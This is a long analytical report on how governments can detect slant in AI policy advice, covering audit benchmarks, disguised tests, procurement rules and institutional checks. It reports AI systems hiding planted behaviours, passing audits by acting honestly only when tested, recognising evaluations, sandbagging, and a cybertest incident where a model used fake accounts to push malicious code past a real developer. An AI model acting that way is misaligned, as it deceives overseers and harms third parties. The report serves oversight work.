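The tests of Chinese models started from a list of Chinese narratives, so they couldn't reveal an American slant. CAISI also had a political brief. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's measurements fit those of independent testers, so the political brief is no reason to reject them, but a government outside both countries has reason to write its own questions.

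A study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that American models can follow foreign censorship too, Fortune (2026) reports. Researchers gave ten commercial models, from five American developers and DeepSeek, identical political prompts about countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The American models sometimes responded as if those laws applied to users elsewhere, which the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy". For example, a foreign ministry outside Thailand that asked such a model about the Thai monarchy might get a more cautious answer than the ministry's own laws require.

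The developer's home country only roughly predicts a model's leanings. *Do language models favor their home countries?* audited four leading models and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared a DeepSeek model with one from OpenAI and found political slant even in answers about culture and lifestyle, particularly in those from DeepSeek. It cites a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues, which found that general-purpose English-language models leaned toward the US Democratic Party. A test limited to openly political questions, or to one country's interests, would miss some of these slants.

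The numerical results from CAISI and NewsGuard are for 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced, so a ministry would have to rerun the questions on the current versions.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model repeats a government's position in 26% of its answers in one language and 7% in another. By the standard used earlier for scored cases, the ministry would need to ask about 56 different questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To tell 7% from 9%, it would need about 2,900 in each. Asking that many questions would be impossible with a human advisor but is easy with a model.

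Asking one question 2,900 times shows very precisely how the model answers that question, but not how it answers others. The harder part is choosing the questions and deciding what an unslanted answer would be. If the question concerns a false claim about an election, the facts settle what an unslanted answer is. If the question is how strict to be on data centres, officials may have to compare the model's answers with those of advisors that have different interests, or check whether it treats data centres differently from similar industries.

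### Searching for slant that nobody suspects

A ministry can't write a targeted test for a slant that it hasn't thought of. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an automated investigator finds hidden behaviours without knowing in advance what they are. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models, which seldom disclose it when asked. The four models with each behaviour differ in how hard they are to audit.

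Several of the behaviours would count as slant in advice to a ministry. One group of models subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. Some slants are tailored to the user. For example, one group gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Other models agree with users who are wrong, promote themselves in summaries, or withhold information from users who might harm animals.

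The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each target, then named up to ten behaviours that the target might have. Another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator could use | How often it named the hidden behaviour |
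|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the target wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

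The three best tools each used another AI model to generate varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. The most successful method requires the target to continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Commercial chatbots rarely offer that, so a ministry with a standard chat subscription would be in the situation shown in the first row.

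Success rates varied widely between models. For the easiest of the four groups, the success rate averaged 51.3% across all the tools, and the best tool reached 86.6%. For the hardest group, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles a future commercial model, so a ministry can't tell which rate to expect.

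Detection also depended on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the models that care about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the ones that defer to users in only 17. With summaries of earlier tests, it identified the deferential models in 41 runs and the animal welfare models in 37. An audit that uses one method will therefore detect some behaviours poorly, and adding another method may partly make up for this.

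### The model that disliked AI regulation

The scepticism about AI regulation is close to the slant a ministry might fear from a developer. In one of the easier models with this behaviour, the investigator found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. Generic questions rarely touched on specific legislation, so the model had few occasions to show its slant.

Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped the investigator find the slant. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks that activity down into recognisable concepts, picked up concepts related to AI governance and criticism of government. This led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the investigator found the slant in 8 of 16 runs. With an activation oracle, which answers questions about the model's internal activity, the investigator found it in 14 of 16. Two of the tools that generate varied prompts did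 slightly better, at 15 of 16, without access to the model's internals.

The difference between 1 and 15 successes is far too large to be due to chance, but the 15 probably overstates how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing their tools, including this one, so they refined the tools partly by checking whether the output gave useful clues about this slant. A ministry that audits an unfamiliar system can't refine its tools on a slant it already knows.

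The models that flatter Anthropic's researchers show how an audit can uncover tailored slant. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the tools for examining internals helped. But when the investigator used a tool that had the model write messages as if it were the user, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This in effect gave the investigator names to try in a paired-prompt test. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

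### Why good clues don't always lead to the answer

More information sometimes made the investigator worse. When it read summaries of earlier tests, it questioned the target model only about a third as often as in ordinary runs. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The adjustment for honesty also caused problems, often making models confess to faults they didn't have.

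The investigator also misread good evidence. Some models grow more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one. A civil servant who knows which industries a vendor has invested in may therefore suspect a slant that an automated tool would not think to check.

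The benchmark may overstate how well audits would work on real systems. The researchers planted each behaviour separately, which may leave clearer traces than a slant that develops gradually throughout training. Their main results also come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. On the other hand, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

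People have sometimes succeeded at similar tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But in another experiment that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

### What a positive result would mean

AuditBench doesn't provide a rate of false alarms on clean models, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. Each run also allows ten guesses, so as many as nine may be wrong even when the investigator succeeds, and a ministry would not know which one to believe. Some guesses that the benchmark counts as wrong may describe real quirks, since the original Llama model has some of its own.

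The chance that a flagged system is actually slanted depends largely on the audit's false-alarm rate. Suppose a government audits 1,000 AI systems, of which 5% are slanted. The audit catches 58% of the slanted ones, the best average in AuditBench, and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The 5% and the 10% are assumptions, since nobody has measured either figure for commercial systems.

| | Audit reports slant | Audit finds nothing |
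|---|---|---|
| 50 slanted systems | 29 | 21 |
| 950 unslanted systems | 95 | 855 |

The audit flags 124 systems, of which only 29 (23%) are slanted. Among the 876 systems that pass, 21 (2.4%) are slanted, so passing the audit only cuts the original 5% risk by about half.

The next table keeps the share of slanted systems at 5% and varies the quality of the audit.

| Slanted systems caught | False alarms | Chance of slant after a positive result | Chance of slant after a clean result |
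|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 10% | 23% | 2.4% |
| 58% | 1% | 75% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 22% | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |

A lower false alarm rate mainly makes an accusation of slant more credible, while a higher detection rate mainly makes a clean result stronger evidence that the system has no slant. At the 22% detection rate for AuditBench's hardest group, a clean result provides almost no such evidence.

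A ministry can use a result that is wrong three times out of four to design a targeted test, but it shouldn't cancel a contract because of it. If the audit suggests a bias against AI regulation, officials can ask the system about 100 pieces of legislation, some on AI and some on comparable technologies. If this second test catches 90% of slanted systems and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, whatever caused the first result, it would flag about 26 slanted systems and 2 unslanted ones among the 124 that the audit flagged. A system flagged by both tests would have a 93% chance of being slanted.

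The starting assumption also matters. Officials might assume that 20% of systems are slanted on a topic where the vendor has a lot to gain. With the original audit, the chance of slant would then be 59% after a positive result and 10% after a clean one.

To estimate the false-alarm rate, auditors can include systems they have good reason to think are clean, without telling the investigator which ones they are. If the audit flagged none of 29 such systems, the auditors could be 95% confident that the rate was below 10%. However, it is difficult to find commercial models that everyone agrees are clean.

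### Tests that the AI can't tell from real work

A system with a conditional slant might pass every audit by giving honest advice whenever it is tested. In a 2024 paper, Eric Olav Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen analysed how to screen for such a system. Their solution relies on *imperfect recall*, meaning that an agent can forget what it previously learned. If the system can't remember earlier tasks, and the tests look exactly like real work, it can't reserve its slanted advice for real work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) discusses delegation to a forgetful AI agent as one application of imperfect recall.

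A simplified version shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose the ministry gives a system n tests and uses it for one real decision only if it passes them all. The tests always detect slant. Since every task looks the same to the system, it has to slant its advice with the same probability, x, each time. The chance that it passes every test and then slants the real advice is

x(1 − x)ⁿ

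A system that slants its advice with probability x is most likely to pass all n tests and then slant the real decision when x = 1/(n + 1). With nine tests, that means slanting its advice one time in ten. Such a system would fail at least one test 61% of the time and get slanted advice through to the real decision in only 3.9% of cases.

Suppose the system recognises 90% of the tests and gives honest advice in those, but never mistakes the real decision for a test. The chance that it slants its advice on the real decision without first being caught in a test becomes x(1 − 0.1x)ⁿ.

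| Number of tests | Slanted advice gets through if the system recognises no tests | If it recognises 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 39% |
| 99 | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The ministry then needs about ten times as many tests for the same protection. If the system recognised every test, no number of tests would be enough. A test that fails to detect slant has the same effect as one the system recognises, so a ministry gains as much from scoring tests more accurately as from making them harder to recognise.

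Disguised tests can also restrain a system that is already in use. If nine requests in ten are tests, the system benefits on average from slanting only when its gain from slanting a real answer is more than nine times its loss from slanting in a test. As in the inspection game, this deters only a system whose behaviour responds to such gains and losses. But screening can also detect slant that the system didn't plan, such as slant that training happened to tie to certain topics, provided that the tests cover those topics.

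It is hard to make a test look exactly like real work. A made-up ministry, an unusually neat set of documents or an implausible date could reveal to the AI system that it is being tested. The safest material is probably real requests from officials, which the ministry can reuse with the original attachments. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists a similar method, simulated deployment, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

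### When a model recognises the test

Good results are ambiguous when a system recognises that it is being tested, as a dispute over cybersecurity tests illustrates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

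XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Although the incident did not involve policy advice, a ministry would face the same uncertainty if a new version of its AI system did better on a test for slant.

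The case also shows the value of repeating a test. At a rate of 9 in 43, a tester who ran the model only three times would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Training can undermine a test even if the model never detects that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Similarly, if a test for policy slant is published, a developer might remove the slant from the model's answers to the test questions and leave it everywhere else, perhaps without intending to. Ministries that keep some of their questions private can check for this by comparing scores on the private and published questions.

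### How far the evidence rules out misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that a company's models have no serious hidden objectives. It relies on four kinds of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each alone supports a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" for severe misalignment across all contexts, and together they support "very unlikely". The stronger rating is justified only if the four don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness is that models can recognize when they are being tested, which Anthropic concedes may be more common than it believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, but a model may be worst at detecting faults it shares.

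The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Its reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were effective. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR may be able to learn more in future because, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

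METR's reassurance doesn't extend to slanted advice. A model that might lack the capabilities to cause a catastrophe could still easily leave a study out of a briefing or recommend 50 when the evidence supports 60.

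## Institutional arrangements that keep slant detectable

To detect slant, a government needs evidence from outside the AI system, such as an analyst's own estimate, a rival's objection or the answers other officials received. This evidence becomes scarcer as the government relies more on AI, because staff stop doing the analysis themselves. Whether the government still has such evidence depends on what it decides in advance about who argues each side, how often somebody checks the advice, what records it keeps and who audits the vendor.

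### Separate advocates for each side

Courts have separate lawyers find the evidence for each side. In "Advocates" (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why dividing the work can produce more information. "Sequential Advocacy" (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out their model, in which a decision maker can choose option A, option B or the status quo. Finding the evidence for either option takes effort that the decision maker can't verify, so she can base researchers' rewards only on the decision.

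A single researcher whose bonus depends on a change of policy has little reason to investigate both options, A and B. If she finds evidence for both, the findings cancel out, the status quo remains and she gets no bonus. Suppose each search costs 10 days' pay and succeeds 40% of the time. To get one researcher to do both searches, the decision maker has to pay her an average of 60 days' pay. Two advocates, each paid a bonus if their own option wins, cost an average of only 20 in total. If searches succeed at least half the time, no bonus will make one researcher do both. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

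Training that rewards an AI system whenever officials adopt its proposals could affect its advice much as a bonus affects a human adviser's. A ministry can avoid this by asking for the strongest case for each option in separate sessions. Beniers and colleagues found that advocates who take turns searching for information cost less than advocates who search at the same time, but the decision takes longer. With AI systems, the delay may be only minutes.

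Opposing advocates can also correct for selective evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved in a separate paper on competition that adding persuaders, or making their interests more opposed, cannot reduce the information they reveal. In their earlier example, the prosecutor's investigation left 60 defendants, each with a 50% chance of guilt, and the judge convicted them all. A defence lawyer could respond with a test that proves just one of them guilty. The chance of guilt for each of the other 59 would then fall to 49%, and the judge would acquit them. The prosecutor would need a more accurate investigation to convict anyone else. Ravindran and Cui (2020) proved in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that with two possible states and directly opposed advocates, every equilibrium reveals the truth.

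Advocates that only look independent offer much less protection. *How the insiders win* (Bownds, 2021) quotes research by Bertrand and colleagues on comments to US regulators about proposed rules. Soon after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's. Regulators' discussions of the final rules were also closer to the company's comments when its recent grantees had commented too.

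Two AI advocates that run on the same model can share a slant. A ministry can instead have different models each argue for and against strict rules. If one makes a clearly weaker case for strict rules than the other, that model may lean toward leniency. If both make a weak case for them, either the evidence is weak or the models share a slant, and the ministry needs a human advocate to find out which.

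### How far to defer to the advice

Legislatures take advice from committees that may be biased. In 1987 the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel compared two rules for handling a committee's bill. Under an *open rule*, the whole chamber can amend the bill, so the bill is only advice and a biased committee has reason to be vague. Under a *closed rule*, the chamber must accept the bill or keep the existing law. This gives the committee more of what it wants, but also more reason to study the issue and put what it learns into the bill. The chamber may be better off under the closed rule if the committee's bias is moderate.

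In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein made a similar argument for letting a biased expert decide. The table applies his argument to an advisor that leans toward strictness, using the cheap-talk model with a scale from 0 to 100, and shows the ministry's typical error in points.

| The ministry's rule | Bias of 12 points | Bias of 35 points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advisor | 29 | 29 |
| Listen, then decide freely | 19 | 29 |
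| Adopt every recommendation | 12 | 35 |
| Adopt recommendations up to a cap | 11 | 26 |

The best cap is 100 minus the bias, which is 88 for the first advisor and 65 for the second. A cap protects the ministry where the advisor's exaggeration would do most harm, but the ministry needs to know which way the advisor is biased to choose the cap.

Deference makes constant slant easier to measure. If the ministry adopts every recommendation, its decisions will be 12 points too strict on average, and outcomes can reveal this. If officials rewrite the advice, their own leanings mix with the system's. But the argument for deference is weaker for current AI systems than for committees, because the language models in the cheap-talk experiments gave precise figures even when they had a stake in the decision. A ministry can get the same benefit without deferring by storing each original recommendation.

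### Checks that continue when nothing turns up

Checking a fixed share of briefs can deter a vendor from deliberately slanting them, but a ministry that keeps finding nothing will want to stop. It can make stopping harder by writing the share into law and giving the work to a unit outside the minister's office. This arrangement takes up analysts' time and leaves the ministry less free to reassign them in a crisis.

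Such a unit still depends on its budget. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), an article for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, reports that the small federal office meant to ensure the security of the government's cloud services was an early target of DOGE's cost cuts. A legislature could make such cuts easier to notice by allowing a ministry to renew its AI contract only after it has published the year's checks.

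### Logs that a central team can compare

An official who reviews one answer can't see that hundreds of colleagues received the same slanted advice. AlgorithmWatch therefore argues that safeguards must compare AI use across users.

A central team with access to stored prompts and answers can run paired-prompt tests on officials' real questions instead of having to guess them, as AlgorithmWatch did. The team can also check whether colleagues with different views received different accounts of the same evidence.

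Logs are easy to collect, but they are sensitive to keep because a foreign intelligence service would learn a great deal from a ministry's prompts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, has a new contract clause that defines a category for this information. The category covers records that exist because the government used AI and that reveal how the government works.

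Officials who fear embarrassment may switch to private accounts if their chatbot use is logged. A log of official use would also miss sessions like those of Germany's digital minister, which his ministry apparently doesn't count as official. AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or merely creates paperwork. That probably depends on whether someone is assigned to analyse the logs.

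### Several vendors

A ministry with several AI systems can compare their answers to open questions. This requires additional contracts and security reviews, and adding systems helps less than one might expect because different models make many of the same mistakes. Two products from different sellers may even run on the same model.

US guidance partly addresses this overlap. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, includes a clause requiring contractors that adapt another company's model to explain their changes on request. But the letter also directs staff to prioritize American AI. This may be sensible for security, but it excludes the foreign systems most likely to reveal a slant that American developers share. A ministry could use a foreign model for comparison on public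 questions without giving it any government data.

### Staff who can do the analysis unaided

The strongest protection against a slant that all AI systems share is an estimate that no AI system influenced. Suppose a ministry produces 500 briefs a year with AI and has analysts write their own versions of 50 of them, without AI and before seeing the AI versions. If the two recommendations typically differ by 25 points for reasons other than slant, 50 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point slant. At five days per brief, the analysts' versions take 250 days of work a year.

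A consistent gap doesn't show which side is slanted, because analysts have leanings too, but it does show the ministry where to look. The exercise also keeps staff in practice at writing briefs from the original sources, a skill they need for every other kind of check.

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 to give both parties estimates independent of the president's. The office publishes reviews of its own forecasts, so outsiders can check its work for slant. These reviews have generally found its economic forecasts about as accurate as those of the administration and private forecasters. Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995, which shows that nonpartisan analysts depend on the continued support of the politicians who pay for them.

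Capable staff won't necessarily question the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) discusses federal examiners who use AI to look for fraud. He argues that people deciding under pressure will predictably rely too much on a risk score, and that audits should cover how people use the tools as well as whether the model is accurate. A ministry could follow this advice by recording how often officials change an AI recommendation and whether their changes improve it.

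### What intelligence agencies learned

After misjudging Iraq's weapons, US intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis in 2007. Analysts must explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Officials could require the same of AI briefs. But a model can easily add a section called "alternatives" to a slanted brief, so the format alone is weak evidence of balance.

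Standards are more useful when they produce judgments that somebody can score. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were very accurate, but the analysts were systematically underconfident. Readers could have corrected for this error, which Mandel and Barnes could detect because the analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts.

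Written dissent can preserve a warning even when it doesn't change the decision. In the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence didn't make a compelling case for an active nuclear weapons programme. It was right, but the majority view prevailed. The State Department has had a formal dissent channel for its diplomats since 1971. When around 1,000 of them used it in 2017 to oppose President Trump's travel ban, his press secretary suggested they could leave. Officials who suspect slant in a minister's favourite AI system would need better protection.

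A rival team brought in as a check can add its own slant, as happened in the best-known case. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts, known as Team B, reassess the Soviet threat using the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. Most members of the panel on Soviet aims were already known for hard-line views. The panel concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, but several of its estimates proved far too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the true number. It even treated the lack of evidence for a new anti-submarine system as a possible sign that one existed.

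Team B argued that the Soviet threat was larger than the official estimate, but the CIA didn't appoint a third team to argue that it was smaller. A ministry makes the same mistake if it asks a second AI system to challenge the first one's advice from only one direction.

### Auditors and who pays them

Independent auditors can find more slant than a ministry's own staff if they have access to the model's instructions, training records and internal activity. Audits are expensive, developers worry that they will expose trade secrets, and even good ones miss many hidden behaviours. An auditor also has to be willing to report bad news about the company that gave it access.

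Dudley reports that the US government relies on "independent" assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims, and that those companies pay the assessors. This gives an assessor a reason to please the client. The finding concerns cybersecurity, but AI audits paid for the same way would have the same conflict of interest. A government could instead collect a fee from developers, choose the auditor itself and publish the results.

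Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law, like similar ones in New York and California, mainly addresses severe safety risks, so a developer could pass an audit without anyone having tested its models' advice on data-centre rules.

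Government auditors also need independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office asked staff at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. CAISSI appears to be the new name of the centre that measured political slant in Chinese models. If the White House influenced which models the centre tested or which results it published, other agencies would have less reason to trust a finding of no slant.

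### What US procurement rules require

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to apply two "unbiased AI principles" when they buy language models. *Truth-seeking* means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means a model doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developers don't intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

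*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts, obtain basic documentation and give staff a way to report violations. They may also request the model's standing instructions and the results of the vendor's bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. The rules exempt national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there too. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the government extends them.

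These rules would miss much of the slant that a ministry should worry about. A model's preference for its developer's data centres is commercial rather than ideological, and other slants are unintentional. The truth-seeking principle could cover both, but only once someone had shown that the answers misrepresent the evidence. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for an outside auditor to examine the model's internal activity.

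The Department of Energy's clause, in force since May 2026, comes closer to keeping slant detectable. Contractors must run bias tests on questions the department has approved, with paired prompts where feasible, and confirm every year that the system still complies. They must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality and provide features that let the department log and audit conversations. The department can withhold payment from a contractor that fails to fix a problem. But contractors run the tests themselves, and the department sees a summary only if it asks.

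The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Large technology companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" wording in an earlier draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version drops most of that wording and calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors toward accuracy and objectivity. More usefully, it allows the government to run its own automated tests for bias. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, but they can report only the changes they notice. If the government reran a fixed set of questions after every update, it would not have to rely on contractors to notice these changes.

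The clause covers AI products that the government buys, such as chatbots and AI-enabled document tools. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally. The clause therefore might not cover a consultancy that drafts a policy report with its own AI system, even though any slant in the report would still reach the officials who read it. The clause is currently GSA policy, and formal rulemaking is still to follow.

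The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to its purchase. Officials can therefore set stricter terms for a system that advises on strategy than for one that sorts invoices, but they can also accept weak terms when they are in a hurry.

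### Early government access to new models

An executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The programme is voluntary, concentrates on models with strong hacking abilities and gives the government no authority to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

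The same access would allow testers to compare a new version's policy advice with the old one's before officials use it. Nothing public suggests that they do this. The administration finalised the framework in August but hasn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it isn't clear which models the framework covers or who may see it. In November the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Vendors and careful testers both have reason to want the test questions kept secret, but outsiders can't judge whether the programme would find slant if the government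 won't say what it tests for.

### British, German and Swiss guidance

European guidance focuses more on how officials should use AI than on what vendors must reveal. The British government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and tells officials to review and validate AI outputs. AlgorithmWatch objects that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines, also from 2025, call for traceable results and human oversight but let each authority decide which steps can involve AI. They also recommend trying several prompts, which helps against tailored slant but not against constant slant.

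Switzerland's centre for AI expertise in the federal administration has the most demanding principle, which is that officials must be able to justify at any time a decision they based on results from generative AI. An official who can do so has at least understood the argument, although she may still not know what the AI left out. AlgorithmWatch would like the Swiss to specify how officials should meet this standard.

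All three documents are guidance for officials rather than laws with penalties. AlgorithmWatch's survey of them found little on biases that fact-checking does not catch. None of the provisions the survey describes sets a rate of checks or requires a central team to compare logs.

### When the government wants the slant

All these arrangements work only if the government wants to find slant. A minister who has already decided on deregulation may prefer an AI system that supplies arguments for it, and may see unaided analysts, dissent channels and auditors as obstacles. Nothing inside the ministry can reliably stop such a minister, because the minister controls its budget and staff.

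Slanted advice that a ministry requests from an AI system would mostly mislead people outside the ministry, in the legislature, the courts and the public. They need their own analysts and a right to see the records. If a ministry presents an AI brief as a neutral review, they can then check the stored prompt to see whether somebody asked for only one side of the case. This safeguard is much weaker when the government refuses to release prompts or the legislature shares the minister's aims. Records can still help a later government or a historian, but by then the decision may be impossible to reverse.

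### When a neutrality rule creates slant

A government that can require neutrality can also define it. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. A developer that wants federal contracts might make its model favour the administration's views on the subject. If every vendor did the same, the rule would create a slant shared by all the systems, and comparing them would not reveal it. The GSA clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments, but the government can still assess models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses.

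Abandoning tests for political slant would leave developers to define neutrality. A better approach is to change the evidence in a question and check whether the advice changes accordingly, which doesn't require testers to decide which policy is right. Opposing parties could each write half of the questions, and an office that neither controls could publish the results while keeping some questions private. This would reduce the government's influence over the test but not remove it, because people would still disagree about which evidence should count.

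### The cost in speed

Officials use AI largely because it is fast, and every safeguard slows them down. If the rules are too burdensome, staff will evade them, or a rival department will get its proposal to the minister first. AlgorithmWatch argues that safeguards and the friction they bring are essential to democracy, which is true but won't persuade an official on a tight deadline.

The safeguards take less time than they seem to if the government applies the slow ones only to a sample of briefs. Suppose a ministry writes 500 briefs a year, and each takes five days without AI and one day with it. AI then saves 2,000 days a year. Rewriting 50 of the briefs by hand takes 250 days, and checking another 50 against their sources takes 50 days, which together use 15% of the time saved. Logging is automatic, and a testing team can run paired prompts overnight.

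The ministry can also do the sampling after an urgent decision. This doesn't protect that decision, but it reveals any pattern of slant before the next one. For a single irreversible choice, such as whether to use force, the ministry should accept the delay and check the advice beforehand.

### Which arrangement finds which slant

The table assumes that each arrangement has the staff and access it needs.

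| Arrangement | Constant slant | Tailored slant | Conditional slant | Slant shared by all vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate advocates | Yes, if they lean in different directions | Partly, because each has a fixed side to argue | Yes, if one has an opposing interest in the topic | Only with a human advocate |
| Deference up to a cap | Only through outcomes | No | No, but the cap limits the harm | Only through outcomes |
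| Checks at a fixed rate | Yes, if checkers return to the sources | Partly | Yes, with extra checks on suspect topics | Yes, if people do the checking |
| Logs compared across users | No | Yes | Partly, by comparing similar topics | No |
| Several vendors | Yes, if only one system has the slant | Weakly, because many models flatter users | Yes, if the vendors' interests differ | No |
| Analysts working without AI | Yes, with enough paired briefs | Only if it leans one way overall | Only on the topics they cover | Yes, unless they share it |
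| Independent auditors with deep access | Yes, if they have an outside benchmark | Yes | Yes, mainly on topics they already suspect | Only with an outside benchmark |
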